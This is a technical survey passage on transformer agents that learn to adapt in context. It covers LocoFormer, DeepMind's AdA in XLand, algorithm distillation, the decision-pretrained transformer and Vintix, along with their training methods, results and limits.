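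Walking robots need less memory but have to act much faster. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, trained one transformer on about 100,000 randomly generated simulated robots, with two or four legs and sometimes wheels. The network isn't told what body it has, and it keeps its memory after a fall. To limit computation, it splits the history into segments of 128 steps and uses stored vectors from the previous segment. Those vectors contain information from the segment before, so a six-layer network can reach back 896 steps, or about 18 seconds. Gradients don't pass back through the stored vectors, which makes training faster but gives it less control over what the vectors preserve.

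Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in its training. They scored progress towards a goal from 0 to 1:

| Controller | Average score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no time to adapt beforehand | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds | 0.98 |
| Transformer with 64 steps of memory and a description of the body | 0.78 |
| GRU with the same training as LocoFormer | 0.37 |
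| Transformer trained on the robot in question | 0.99 |

The short-memory transformer nearly matched LocoFormer on several robots but scored only 0.07 on a two-legged robot without ankles, so long memory mattered most for unusual bodies. On real robots, LocoFormer recovered within two or three seconds when the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then began to move forward by swinging its thighs further. When a robot had to balance on two legs without ankle motors, it fell at first but walked steadily on the third attempt. Training LocoFormer took 500 times as much computation as training a controller for a single robot.

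More memory doesn't always help. AMAGO's success on unfamiliar versions of robot-arm tasks fell slightly with longer histories, perhaps because the network memorised details of a small set of training tasks. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) gave two transformers up to 10,000 steps of experience with unfamiliar partners, and they still did badly in the hardest settings. Both had learned by imitation, so the cause may be their training rather than their memory.

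### Newer agents

The reward-trained transformers described here are small compared with language models. AMAGO-2's largest video-game agent had 24 million weights, and ReLIC's policy had 4.5 million, not counting a pretrained vision network that stayed fixed. Gato, which learned by prediction, was far larger.

*METTA*, from October 2026, reduces the computation needed for memory instead of making the network bigger. Within an attempt, it stores experience in the weights of small internal networks, which it adjusts at every step and resets before the next attempt. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the attempt, not its square. These temporary weights act as a hidden state, while the weights learned in training stay fixed. METTA uses attention only to look up one summary of each earlier attempt. It succeeded more than half the time on kinds of Meta-World task that it had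 not trained on. AMAGO-2's developers had considered this unrealistic with so few training tasks, but METTA's observations included the location of the goal, which makes the problem easier.

The transformer in *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) controlled 12 simulated humanoid robots it hadn't been trained on. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trained language models on reward over several attempts, and found that they matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in unfamiliar environments and that larger models did better. These language models had already learned from text, so their results don't show how well a transformer of the same size would learn from scratch.

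| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores stay close to random | Untrained layers distort the current observation | Normalise only the inputs to each step; start gates nearly closed |
| Attention fixes on a few positions | Attention scores grow too large | Constrain the weights or control attention entropy |
| One task improves while others stall | Large returns dominate the loss | Train the critic by classification and ignore the size of advantages |
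| The agent almost never earns a reward | Chance actions rarely complete an instruction | Relabel stored runs with goals the agent reached |
| Learning is slow with a long history | Updates are rare, and attention can't ignore irrelevant images | Update during the history; add an empty position |

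## DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

DeepMind published AdA in January 2023. Its transformer uses normalisation and gating similar to those that had made earlier agents trainable, so most of what was new was outside the network. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes a simulator that can generate more tasks than any agent could complete, software that picks useful ones, and a smaller agent that serves as a teacher.

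### The task generator

XLand 2.0 is a simulated 3D environment with uneven terrain, scattered with cubes, spheres, pyramids and wall-shaped blocks in black, purple or yellow. AdA sees it in first person, as a 96-by-72-pixel image. Each task combines a world (the terrain and the objects on it) with a game (a goal and a set of rules).

Each goal is a predicate, a statement that is true or false at any moment. Goals use four relations: a player holds an object, one thing sees another, two things touch, or two things are within a metre of each other. A goal can also require one of these relations to be false. AdA receives the goal as a short numerical code and earns reward on every frame in which the goal is true. Each attempt lasts a fixed time, between 10 and 40 seconds, so AdA earns more reward by reaching the goal sooner.

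AdA usually has to find out how the world works. Each game has production rules, which consist of a condition and a list of objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in it vanish and the listed ones appear. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. A task can hide a rule completely, so that AdA knows only that the rule exists. It can also hide one object wherever it occurs in the rules, or show the two objects in a condition but hide what has to happen between them.

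To make a game, the generator picks a goal and adds a chain of one to four rules that a player must trigger to obtain the objects in the goal. It places the ingredients for the first rule in the world, along with up to ten irrelevant objects. Finally, it adds dead ends, which are rules that can use up a necessary object and produce only useless ones. An agent that combines everything it finds will therefore often make the task impossible.

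The developers estimate that this system allows at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks. They generated 25 billion of them in advance, from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games.

During training, a lifetime has one to six attempts. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps at AdA's rate of 7.5 actions per second. A reset between attempts returns every object to its starting position and changes only the direction AdA is facing, so what AdA has learned about the rules and terrain still holds in the next attempt.

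### Wrong Pair Disappears

The developers also made 30 single-player test tasks by hand. In one of them, Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. The task has two rules, both completely hidden. One rule creates the cube from the right combination of objects, and the other destroys objects needed to make it. The terrain has drops that AdA can't climb back up, and AdA can see only a little of it at a time.

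On the first attempt, AdA can't know which combination is right, so it brings objects together and observes the result. If it picks the wrong pair, the objects disappear and AdA can't earn any reward on that attempt. But the reset restores the objects, and AdA's memory now contains what it did and what happened, so it can try another combination on the next attempt. Once a black cube appears, AdA can pick it up and earn reward for as long as it holds the cube.

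In later attempts, AdA collects the right objects more efficiently and combines them correctly, so it holds the cube for more of the available time. In a lifetime of eight attempts, its reward in the last one is close to that of a copy of AdA with extra training on the hand-made tasks.

The developers call AdA's early behaviour "hypothesis-driven exploration". The behaviour is consistent with this description, but also with a simpler habit of trying whatever combination AdA hasn't tried yet.

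### Choosing which tasks to train on

The developers compared two methods for the automatic curriculum, which has to find tasks that suit AdA's current ability.

No-op filtering runs the current version of AdA ten times on a new task, and does the same with a dummy player that never acts. AdA trains on the task only if its results differ from the dummy's, vary between runs, and exceed a set reward in at most five of the ten runs. This excludes tasks that AdA always fails, because its results don't vary, and tasks that it always solves, because it exceeds the set reward too often.

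Prioritised level replay keeps an archive of up to 1,000 tasks. Ideally it would rank them by regret, the difference between the best possible reward and what the agent earns, but nobody knows the best possible reward. The developers used the error in AdA's value estimates instead:

error = |r + γv′ − v|

Here v is AdA's estimate of its future reward at one step, r is the reward it then receives, and v′ is its estimate at the next step. In 20% of draws, the software takes a task from the archive and trains AdA on it. Otherwise, it takes a new task from the pool, measures the error, and adds the task to the archive if the error is larger than the smallest error already there.

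Only the error in the last attempt counts, because large errors are normal in early attempts, when AdA is still exploring. If the estimates are still wrong in the last attempt, AdA probably has more to learn about tasks of that kind. The software averages the error over the steps of the attempt, so longer attempts don't get priority just for their length. It also corrects for the number of attempts.

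Both methods did much better than drawing tasks at random, and prioritised level replay did best, especially in long lifetimes. Both chose simple tasks at first and more complex ones as AdA improved, although neither measures complexity.

### The network and its losses

At each step, AdA combines the image, the goal, the visible rules, its last action and reward, and the time and attempts remaining into one vector. It feeds this vector into a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores vectors from earlier steps, as LocoFormer does. The Transformer-XL has six layers and stores 300 steps, so information can reach it from up to 1,800 steps ago, which is four minutes, or six attempts of the maximum length.

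The developers trained the network with an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm called Muesli. A small LSTM takes the transformer's output and predicts rewards, values and action probabilities for the current step and the next four. Muesli has a loss for each kind of prediction:

L(reward) = Σ (r̂ᵢ − rᵢ)²

L(value) = Σ (v̂ᵢ − Gᵢ)²

L(policy) = Σ KL(πᵢ* ‖ π̂ᵢ)

Each sum runs over the five steps, and a hat marks a prediction. The first loss compares predicted rewards with those AdA received. The second compares predicted values with G, an estimate of the return that combines actual rewards with the network's own later estimates. In the third, KL measures how far the predicted action probabilities are from a target π*, and is zero when they match.

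Muesli computes the target by multiplying each action's probability under the current policy by e^A, where A is the action's estimated advantage after rescaling and clipping, and then normalizing the probabilities to sum to one. This shifts probability towards actions that seem better than average. Suppose there are only two actions, with equal probability and advantages of +1 and −1. The factors are 2.72 and 0.37, so the new target is 88% for the first and 12% for the second. Clipping limits how much a single extreme estimate can change the policy. Muesli also has a smaller auxiliary loss that directly improves the immediate choice of action.

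AdA thus learns a partial model of its world. The model predicts rewards, values and AdA's own actions, but not what AdA will see.

### A teacher trained on reward

AdA didn't learn from reward alone at every stage. The developers first trained a smaller agent, with 23 million weights in its transformer and 76 million in total, for 25 billion steps. This teacher started from random weights and learned from reward. They then started a new, larger network and, for its first four billion steps, added a loss for differing from the teacher:

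L(teacher) = Σ KL(π(teacher) ‖ π̂ᵢ)

During this period, AdA chose its own actions, and the teacher supplied the probability it would have given each action after the same history. The developers call this kickstarting. AdA then continued training on its ordinary losses. Neither network was trained on human text or behaviour, so AdA still counts as trained from scratch, even though it began partly by imitating another agent.

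The teacher made a large difference to big models. In a test on two-player tasks, the developers trained transformers with 23 million and 265 million weights for 22 billion steps. Without a teacher, the larger model did much worse than the smaller one. When both had a 23-million-weight teacher, the larger model did clearly better.

A teacher's greater knowledge can't fully explain the benefit. In another experiment, the student was the same size as its teacher, and the developers counted the teacher's experience as part of the student's total. The student still did much better than the teacher would have done by continuing to train, as shown by a run in which the teacher trained for the same total. A third generation improved further, but by less. The developers suspect that a network forms poor internal representations early in training, when its behaviour is still bad, and has trouble getting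 rid of them. A new network with a competent teacher can avoid this.

It is less certain that large models need a teacher. The developers trained their main two-player agent for 70 billion steps, over three times as long as the models in this test, and a large model without a teacher might have caught up by then.

### Results on unfamiliar tasks

The main single-player agent had 169 million weights in its transformer and 353 million in total. It trained for 100 billion steps, equivalent to over 400 years of play at AdA's speed. This took about four weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips, after a week spent training the teacher. AdA was still improving when training stopped.

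In the main test, the developers gave AdA 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, none of which shared its game or terrain with a training task. AdA played lifetimes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 attempts. The 8- and 13-attempt lifetimes were longer than any in training. AdA's score was its reward in the final attempt divided by the highest final-attempt reward of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks.

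AdA's scores rose with more attempts on over 80% of the tasks. The largest improvement came from adding a second attempt, but AdA kept improving with more. With one attempt, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single attempts, so learning to adapt hadn't made its first attempt worse.

However, AdA apparently didn't explore more when it had more attempts. An agent that gave up early reward for information would score lower on the first attempt of a long lifetime. AdA's first-attempt scores were almost identical whether the lifetime had one attempt or eight, even though its inputs included the number of attempts remaining. The developers suggest that this may be the best policy in XLand, or that training may have made AdA short-sighted by counting rewards from every attempt and discounting later ones.

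In XLand, an agent often doesn't have to give up reward to explore. In a hand-made task called Two Doors, the goal object is behind one of two large objects at opposite ends of the world, and AdA has time to reach only one of them. Going to either one gives it a chance of immediate reward and also shows it where to go next time. AdA's results are therefore good evidence that it adapts when exploring sacrifices little reward, but they don't show that it would give up immediate reward for information, as an agent must in the two-armed example with a safe arm.

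### The comparison with people

DeepMind recruited 100 people to play the 30 hand-made tasks. Each person first practised on 23 other tasks to learn the controls and the kinds of rule in XLand. Since a person's memory of a task can't be erased, each person had only one series of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 attempts at each task. DeepMind varied the order of the tasks and kept similar ones apart. This gave about 19 human results for each combination of task and number of attempts.

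Median scores rose with the number of attempts for both people and AdA, and AdA's rose at least as steeply, particularly over the first few attempts. The claim that AdA adapts on a human timescale is based on this result.

It is harder to say which was better overall. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, but they also had advantages, including a much sharper image and unlimited time to read the goal and any visible rules before each attempt. The developers therefore also presented the results with each side's scores divided by its own maximum. This allows a fairer comparison of how quickly the two improved, but removes any difference in their best performance.

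Human players and AdA each solved a task that the other couldn't. In Spacer Tool, a player must bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player has to push them with a third object. AdA failed at this, probably because such situations are extremely rare in XLand. The human players failed at a version of Small Workstation with visible rules, where a player combines eight objects on top of a plateau without knocking them off. The developers attribute this failure to the precise control the task requires.

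The developers also used scores on the hand-made tasks to choose the training settings for their best agent, so those tasks were not a fully independent test, even though AdA never trained on them beforehand. They report that they did little tuning, so the effect on the scores may be small. The 1,000 generated tasks are a cleaner test of adaptation, but they have no human scores for comparison.

### Two players

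The developers trained a separate agent for cooperation. Its transformer had 265 million weights, and the whole agent had 533 million. Half of its tasks were single-player, and the other half had two players with the same goal. Its partners came from a pool that at first contained only a player that acted at random. Every 500 million steps, the developers added a copy of the current agent to the pool, so the partners became more capable over time.

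Scores rose with more attempts on almost 90% of the held-out two-player tasks. The clearest example of cooperation is a hand-made task called Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly. An opaque wall separates the players, and neither can move two of the three starting objects. They must pass three objects over the wall in a particular order. Two copies of the agent explored at first, sometimes separately, and after several attempts settled into dividing the work. Their only reward was for reaching their shared goal.

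The developers also selected 216 test tasks that one player could complete alone. Two copies of the agent did much better on these than one copy with a partner that acted at random. The developers take this as a sign that the copies were dividing the work, but a random partner can also hurt performance by getting in the way or triggering a dead-end rule. Comparing the pair with one copy and a partner that stood still would have measured the benefit of a second player more directly.

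### Scaling

The developers varied the size of the network, the length of its memory and the range of training tasks.

| What they varied | Range | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer weights | 6 million to 265 million | Higher with more weights |
| Memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher with longer memory |
| Task pool | 200 million or 25 billion | Higher with the larger pool |
| Terrain | One empty room or many worlds | Large models benefited only with many worlds |

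Larger networks and longer memories helped most in lifetimes with many attempts, so they improved adaptation more than initial performance. Scores rose in roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, as they often do for language models. However, the range of sizes was narrower than in language model studies, and the models were still improving.

These comparisons of model size gave every model the same number of training steps, which took much more computation for a large model than a small one. When the developers gave each model the same amount of computation instead, the best transformer had about 57 million weights. The smallest model could then train for 97 billion steps, but the largest for only five billion, four billion of them with the teacher. The developers suspected that their software was inefficient at choosing actions with large models. When they counted only the computation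 for updating the weights, larger models were still better, but by a smaller margin.

AdA's scores on five attempts kept rising as its memory grew from 1,800 steps to 4,200, even though five attempts take at most 1,500 steps. The 1,800-step figure is a theoretical limit. With that memory, AdA can directly access only the last 300 steps, and information from earlier steps reaches it only indirectly, through several layers. A longer memory gives it direct access to more of the past.

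Larger networks also needed more tasks, and more varied ones. Going from 200 million tasks to 25 billion helped a 75-million-weight transformer more than a 23-million-weight one, which suggests that large models overfit the smaller pool. In a single empty room with 5,000 starting arrangements, scores fell once the transformer had more than 42 million weights, but with varied terrain they kept rising with size up to at least 75 million weights. The agents in these two settings had different teachers, however, so the terrain may not account for the whole difference.

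### Longer lifetimes

An AdA agent trained on up to six attempts stopped improving after about 13 attempts. The developers then trained agents on up to 24 attempts, and these agents kept improving for longer, over lifetimes of more than 30 minutes.

DeepMind also wanted to extend the agent's memory without using more computation. They put a GRU before the transformer to summarise recent steps, and gave the transformer only every fourth summary. This extended the memory from 1,800 steps to 7,200.

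Training on more attempts helped even with the original memory. Extending the memory alone didn't help, because the agent had never had a reason to use information from so long ago. Doing both worked best.

### Learning from a demonstration

AdA can also adapt using another agent's experience. In one test, a fine-tuned copy controlled AdA's body during the first attempt while AdA received the usual observations. AdA then played the remaining attempts itself. It had never trained with such demonstrations.

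The median score on the hand-made tasks dropped when AdA took over, so AdA didn't copy the demonstration perfectly. But for every number of attempts, the score stayed above that of an AdA that had seen no demonstration. AdA did best after demonstrations of short routes and of solutions with one or two rules. With three or more rules, it usually remembered only some of them and went back to exploring. Some demonstrations of long routes probably didn't fit in its memory.

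A demonstration could also correct a bias in AdA's behavior. In one task, AdA had to choose between a path to a yellow cube on the right and a path to a black cube on the left. Without a demonstration, it tended to go left even when the goal was the yellow cube. After watching a person go right, it went right on its next attempt. But in six tasks with human demonstrations, AdA never acquired an ability it had completely lacked. For example, it still failed at Spacer Tool after watching a person do it.

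### Limits of the evidence

A score of 1 means that AdA did as well as its fine-tuned copy, which may not be the best possible performance. Both AdA and the copy failed at Spacer Tool, for example, so comparing them wouldn't reveal AdA's weakness there. The human results are useful partly because they provide a standard independent of AdA's training.

All the tests took place in XLand, with the same few shapes, colours and relations as in training. The 1,000 test tasks have new games and terrain, but they come from the same generator. AdA's rising scores on these tasks show that it can work out new combinations of familiar elements. They are little evidence of how it would do in a different simulator or with a real robot, and they don't establish whether it pursues goals in any stronger sense.

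Most comparisons between training methods used a single run per setting. To check how much chance affected the results, the developers trained five copies of the 76-million-weight agent from different random starting weights. The standard deviation of the median score was at most 0.04, much smaller than the differences they report elsewhere. They didn't repeat this check for the largest models, whose training without a teacher had gone badly and might be less predictable. They also changed the settings between experiments, and warn against comparing scores across them.

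### The 2026 review and open reproductions

Hoppmann and Scholz end their history of meta-reinforcement learning with AdA, which they treat as the field's leading example of a large general-purpose agent. DeepMind presents AdA as an extension of RL², and none of the losses it lists trains the network to output an explicit probability distribution representing uncertainty about the current task. This description doesn't support Hoppmann and Scholz's classification of AdA as a transformer version of VariBAD, an earlier method in which part of the network outputs such a distribution. If AdA has beliefs about its task, they are somewhere in the transformer's stored vectors, and a researcher would have to decode them, as Mikulik and colleagues did with much simpler agents.

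The review also concludes that a teacher is necessary for large models, which is a stronger claim than the 22-billion-step comparison supports. Its more practical criticisms are that agents like AdA are expensive to train, and that researchers test their methods on such different benchmarks that the results are hard to compare.

There appears to be no full open reproduction of AdA. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) point out that XLand isn't public and that five weeks of training at DeepMind's scale is beyond most academic groups. They built *XLand-MiniGrid*, a free alternative with similar goals, production rules and dead ends on a flat grid. It can simulate millions of steps per second on one GPU.

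Nikulin and colleagues' own agent is much simpler than AdA. It is a GRU trained in the style of RL², without AdA's teacher or task selection. On the most varied set of tasks, it was still far from optimal after a trillion steps, ten times as many as in AdA's main run. It also did much worse on types of goal left out of training. Experience alone was evidently not enough for this agent. But the experiment doesn't test AdA's method, and its tasks were harder in one respect, because the researchers hid the goal as well as the rules.

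Grigsby and colleagues describe AMAGO as conceptually similar to AdA and have published its code, but they focused on long-term recall and reliable training and didn't try to recreate AdA's results. For *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) used the grid version to record agents learning nearly 30,000 tasks, which took 50,000 GPU hours. Their dataset is for training agents by imitation, and the existing methods they tried on it had difficulty with new tasks.

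The open system most similar to AdA may be ULEE, which Pappalardo (2026) trained on the grid version for up to five billion steps in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*. Like AdA, it uses a Transformer-XL and learns over lifetimes of many attempts, but it sets its own goals during training. A second agent searches each world for situations that the first would find hard to reach even after practice. The first then trains on goals of intermediate difficulty, with an estimated 10% to 90% chance of success.

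On new tasks, ULEE's average return rose by up to three times over 30 attempts. In two of the three benchmarks, though, it earned nothing on 60% of the tasks, even after adapting. Pappalardo also tested a version that measured difficulty by the agent's first attempt instead of its later ones. This version fell further behind on harder benchmarks, which supports AdA's method of selecting tasks by the last attempt.

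## Learning from recorded histories of other agents

AdA and RL² learned to adapt because adapting brought them more reward in training. A transformer can also learn to adapt by predicting what other agents did while they were learning. Laskin and colleagues, also at DeepMind, introduced this method in 2022 and named it algorithm distillation (AD). They recorded agents learning from reward in the usual way, then trained a transformer only to predict those agents' actions.

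### Algorithm distillation

The researchers first collect learning histories. They draw a task at random, train a new agent on it with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and save every observation, action and reward. They repeat this for thousands of tasks. In Dark Room, the agent wanders aimlessly at the start of a history and walks straight to the goal by the end.

They then train a single transformer on stretches of these histories, each long enough to cover several attempts. At every step, the transformer takes in what the recorded agent had experienced so far and gives a probability for each action it could take next. Training minimises

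L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where the sums run over all histories n and all steps t. Here aₜ is the action the recorded agent took, oₜ is its observation at that moment, and hₜ₋₁ is everything that came before. An action adds 0.69 to the loss if the transformer gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the transformer gave it 0.9. Language models train on the same loss, with the next token in place of the next action. The history includes rewards, so the transformer can use them as evidence, but nothing in the loss favours actions that bring more reward.

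To test the transformer, the researchers give it a new task and an empty context, and sample its actions from the probabilities it outputs. The actions and the resulting rewards are added to the context, while the weights stay fixed.

### Why predicting a learner reproduces the improvement

Suppose the recorded agents each face two arms and choose the better one 50% of the time on their first attempt, then 60%, 70% and 80% on the next three. A model given only the current attempt has no information about which arm is better, so its best prediction is 50% for each, with an average loss of 0.69.

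A model given earlier attempts can infer from the rewards which arm is better and estimate from the choices how far the agent has progressed. Its average loss is 0.526 if it predicts that the agent will behave on the fourth attempt as it did on the third, and 0.500 if it predicts the improvement to 80%. The most accurate prediction is therefore a policy slightly better than any in the context.

During a test, the transformer acts on this prediction. It chooses the better arm a little more often than that arm was chosen in its context. Its choices are then added to the context, and the next prediction is a little better again. If its predictions are accurate enough, repeating this process produces a learning curve like those in the recordings.

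The example also shows that the training signal for improvement can be weak. Knowing which arm is better reduces the loss far more than anticipating the next improvement. If the agents improved by only one percentage point per attempt, predicting 79% instead of 80% would increase the loss by just 0.0003. The transformer therefore needs either a long enough context or histories that improve fast enough to make the change noticeable.

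### Experiments with AD

Laskin and colleagues trained AD on recordings of UCB, a standard algorithm that gives a bonus to arms it has tried less often, in a bandit task with ten arms and 100 pulls. During training, the odd-numbered arms were more likely to give a reward in 95% of cases, and the researchers reversed this for testing. AD did nearly as well as UCB even after the reversal, but RL² did well only on tasks like those in training. RL² had earned more reward in training by favouring odd arms, whereas AD had learned to predict UCB, which starts with no preference between arms.

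The main tests used simulated spaces with a hidden goal. The grid environments were the usual Dark Room, a 17-by-17 version that gives a single reward per attempt, and Dark Key-to-Door, in which an agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The key and the door can each be in any of 81 cells, which makes 6,561 tasks, and fewer than 2,000 of them appeared in training. In Watermaze, a 3D room with a hidden platform and coloured patterns on the walls, the transformer had to work from camera images. The researchers recorded 2,000 histories for each grid environment and 4,000 for Watermaze.

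AD improved over successive attempts in every test. In the dark grids, it eventually matched an RL² agent trained for a billion steps, and in Watermaze it came within 13%. The researchers treated RL²'s score as an approximate upper limit because RL² could interact with the tasks during training and AD could not. AD's transformer had only four layers and used vectors of 64 numbers. AD improved on new tasks of the same kind, but a simple rule for finding hidden goals might produce the same improvement as a general learning algorithm would.

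### Imitating experts

For comparison, the researchers trained another transformer on recordings of agents that had already finished learning, a method they call expert distillation. It used the same network, loss and context length as AD, so only the recordings differed.

Expert distillation mostly failed to explore. In both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze, its performance stayed flat or got worse over successive attempts. It improved slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, where agents start in random places, sometimes near the key.

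The transformer fails because the recordings it learned from contain no searching. An expert in Dark Room already knows where the goal is and goes straight there, so its recordings don't show what to do after looking in the wrong place. The transformer doesn't know where the goal is when it starts a new task, and its context soon fills with failed attempts unlike anything in its training data.

The researchers also started both transformers with a context taken from an agent partway through learning. Expert distillation roughly maintained that agent's level of performance. AD kept improving until it was close to optimal, and got there sooner when the recorded agent performed better.

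This comparison is strong evidence that the training data matter as well as the training objective. Both transformers learned only to predict actions, but the only one that got better at obtaining reward was the one trained on agents that were themselves improving. AD learned to use the rewards in its context because they helped it predict what a learning agent would do next.

Gato's short context probably isn't the only reason it doesn't improve by trial and error, since expert distillation failed with contexts as long as AD's. Gato would probably have needed different recordings as well as a longer context.

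### Context length and learning speed

AD needed a context of two to four attempts to learn a nearly optimal strategy. Signs of improvement first appeared with a context about as long as one attempt, probably because such a context still contains most of the previous attempt when a new one starts.

AD also learned new tasks from much less experience than the agents it imitated, partly because of how the researchers recorded those agents. In the dark grids, 100 copies of each agent practised the same task in parallel and pooled what they learned, but each history contained only one copy's experience. That copy therefore seemed to learn very quickly. AD learned to improve at the same pace on its own.

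The researchers also trained AD on shortened histories. They trained single agents on Dark Key-to-Door for 2,000 attempts each and kept only every tenth attempt, so each agent seemed to have learned in 200. AD learned much faster than these agents had.

These comparisons count only experience on the new task, not the thousands of training runs needed to make the recordings. The original agents also reached slightly higher final scores than AD, but they used a separate network for each task, while AD used one network for all of them.

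### Predicting the best action

AD imitates each step of a learner's progress, including its mistakes. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) instead trained a transformer to predict the best action from whatever evidence is available, and called it the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT).

Each training example consists of a set D of recorded interactions with a task, a state s in which the agent must act, and the best action a* in that state. The loss is

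L(θ) = −Σⱼ log P(a* | s, Dⱼ)

where Dⱼ contains the first j interactions in D. The transformer therefore practises with different amounts of evidence. The interactions can come from an expert, a learning agent or random actions, because the label a* doesn't depend on who collected them. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) describes DPT as a special case of a more general method, in which one algorithm collects the data and another supplies the actions to predict. In AD, one learner does both.

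DPT's drawback is that it requires knowing the best action in every training task. This is easy in Dark Room, where the best action is a step towards the goal. For harder tasks, researchers can train an ordinary agent on each one and use its actions as labels. When Lee and colleagues tried this in Dark Room, DPT performed about as well as with perfect labels, and better than AD trained on the same data.

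DPT explored as effectively as UCB and Thompson sampling on five-armed bandits, although its training objective includes no reward for exploring. In a ten-by-ten Dark Room with goals it had not trained on, DPT earned 61.5 when given recordings of random behaviour that had earned an average reward of 1.1. When the recordings included a visit to the goal, DPT went straight there. AD made worse use of the same recordings because it had learned to improve on the behaviour in its context rather than to find the best action.

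DPT can also do better than the algorithm that collected its data. In one experiment, the arms' rewards depended on shared features, so pulling one arm gave information about the others. The training data came from a version of Thompson sampling that didn't use these features. DPT did much better than this algorithm, and nearly as well as one that was given the features in advance.

DPT is less robust on some unfamiliar tasks. Lee and colleagues found that it still did well when rewards were noisier than in training, but *In-Context Curiosity* (2025) found that its performance declined as rewards became more variable. Adding a term based on reward-prediction errors to the training objective reduced the decline.

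### Choosing actions from a belief over tasks

DPT explores because it is uncertain about the best action. The most accurate prediction averages over the tasks m that could have produced the recorded interactions D:

P(a | s, D) = Σₘ πₘ*(a | s) P(m | D)

Here πₘ* is the best policy for task m, and P(m | D) is the probability of that task given D. If each task has one best action, the formula gives the probability that action a is the best one. Drawing an action from these probabilities is the same as drawing a task from P(m | D) and acting as if it were the real task. This method is called posterior sampling, and for bandits it is equivalent to Thompson sampling.

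In the earlier two-armed example, where B is better than the safe arm A in 30% of tasks, a perfectly trained DPT would pull B with probability 0.3 on each attempt until it had tried B once, and then always pull the better arm. Its average total reward would be as follows.

| Attempts | Always A | Try B first | Ideal DPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.49 |
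| 6 | 3.00 | 3.55 | 3.28 |

Over six attempts, DPT would earn less reward than an agent that tried B immediately. DPT doesn't compare the reward lost by exploring with the reward gained later, which an agent trained on reward over a whole lifetime can do.

The disadvantage is larger in Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed problem. The informative arm was never the best arm, so an ideal DPT would never choose it and would instead try the others one by one. Its total reward would average 11, compared with 20.55 for the agent trained on reward.

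Lee and colleagues proved that DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling, assuming that the transformer fits its training distribution exactly, the training data cover every relevant situation, and the recorded actions depend only on what the recorded agent had observed. Recordings made by an expert with inside knowledge would violate the last assumption, because the expert's choices would themselves be clues to the best action. In experiments, a DPT trained on recordings that favoured the best action behaved more cautiously, preferring well-tested arms.

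For tasks with several steps, the proof also requires a small change to DPT. The transformer must receive as input the actions it has already chosen in the current attempt, so that it keeps acting on the same guess about the task. Otherwise, an agent in Dark Room might take one step towards one possible goal and the next towards another. The experiments used DPT without this change, so that version only approximates posterior sampling on such tasks.

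### Do trained transformers behave this way?

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real DPT models meet two conditions that posterior sampling implies.

One condition is that irrelevant changes to the evidence should not affect the agent's choices. In a simple bandit, only the number of pulls and the total reward for each arm matter. The researchers sorted the recorded pulls by reward, or replaced each arm's rewards with different numbers that had the same total, neither of which should change the probability of any action.

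The other condition is that an agent's belief should not drift in a predictable direction. In the two-armed example, the agent initially assigns probability 0.3 to B being better. After one pull of B, that probability has a 0.3 chance of becoming 1 and a 0.7 chance of becoming 0, so its average is still 0.3. If the agent expected its future belief to average 0.4, its belief should already be 0.4.

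DPT predicts only actions, so it can't generate the imagined future rewards needed to test for drift. Chen and colleagues therefore built two versions that also predict rewards. One predicts the best action and its reward. The other predicts the next action and reward in recordings of Thompson sampling, so it is similar to AD.

DPT failed every test of irrelevant changes, on three kinds of bandit and with contexts of 25 to 500 pulls. Both new versions failed these tests too. The version that predicts the best action also failed every test for drift, and the other version failed all but two. A network designed to ignore the order of the evidence passed the sorting test automatically but still failed the others, so sensitivity to order can't be the main cause of the failures.

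Even so, the version similar to AD earned almost as much as Thompson sampling in bandits with normally distributed rewards, so good performance is not evidence that a transformer is sampling from a coherent belief.

The tests show that the differences are systematic, but not that they are large, because each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect a very small average difference. The researchers tested only bandits and checked for drift from a single starting context in each setting. Lee and colleagues' proof still holds for an ideal model, but the 2026 results show that the trained transformers at best approximate one.

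### Vintix and Vintix II

The experiments so far used small transformers and simple tasks. *Vintix* (2025) applied AD at a larger scale, to several kinds of control problem. Its agent did well on its training tasks but had limited success on new ones. In *Vintix II* (2026), Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues switched from AD to DPT. They trained a transformer agent with 928 million weights on 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot control, driving and the heating and cooling of buildings, and kept another 46 for testing.

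The researchers made the training data by adding varying amounts of noise to a skilled agent's actions. This produced recordings of good and bad behaviour without saving a full learning history. They then labelled each situation with the action the skilled agent would have taken.

Robot actions are continuous quantities, and several different actions may be good in the same situation. For example, a robot might pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the average of the two actions would take it into the obstacle. Vintix II therefore starts from random numbers and transforms them step by step into an action, so different starting numbers can lead to different good actions.

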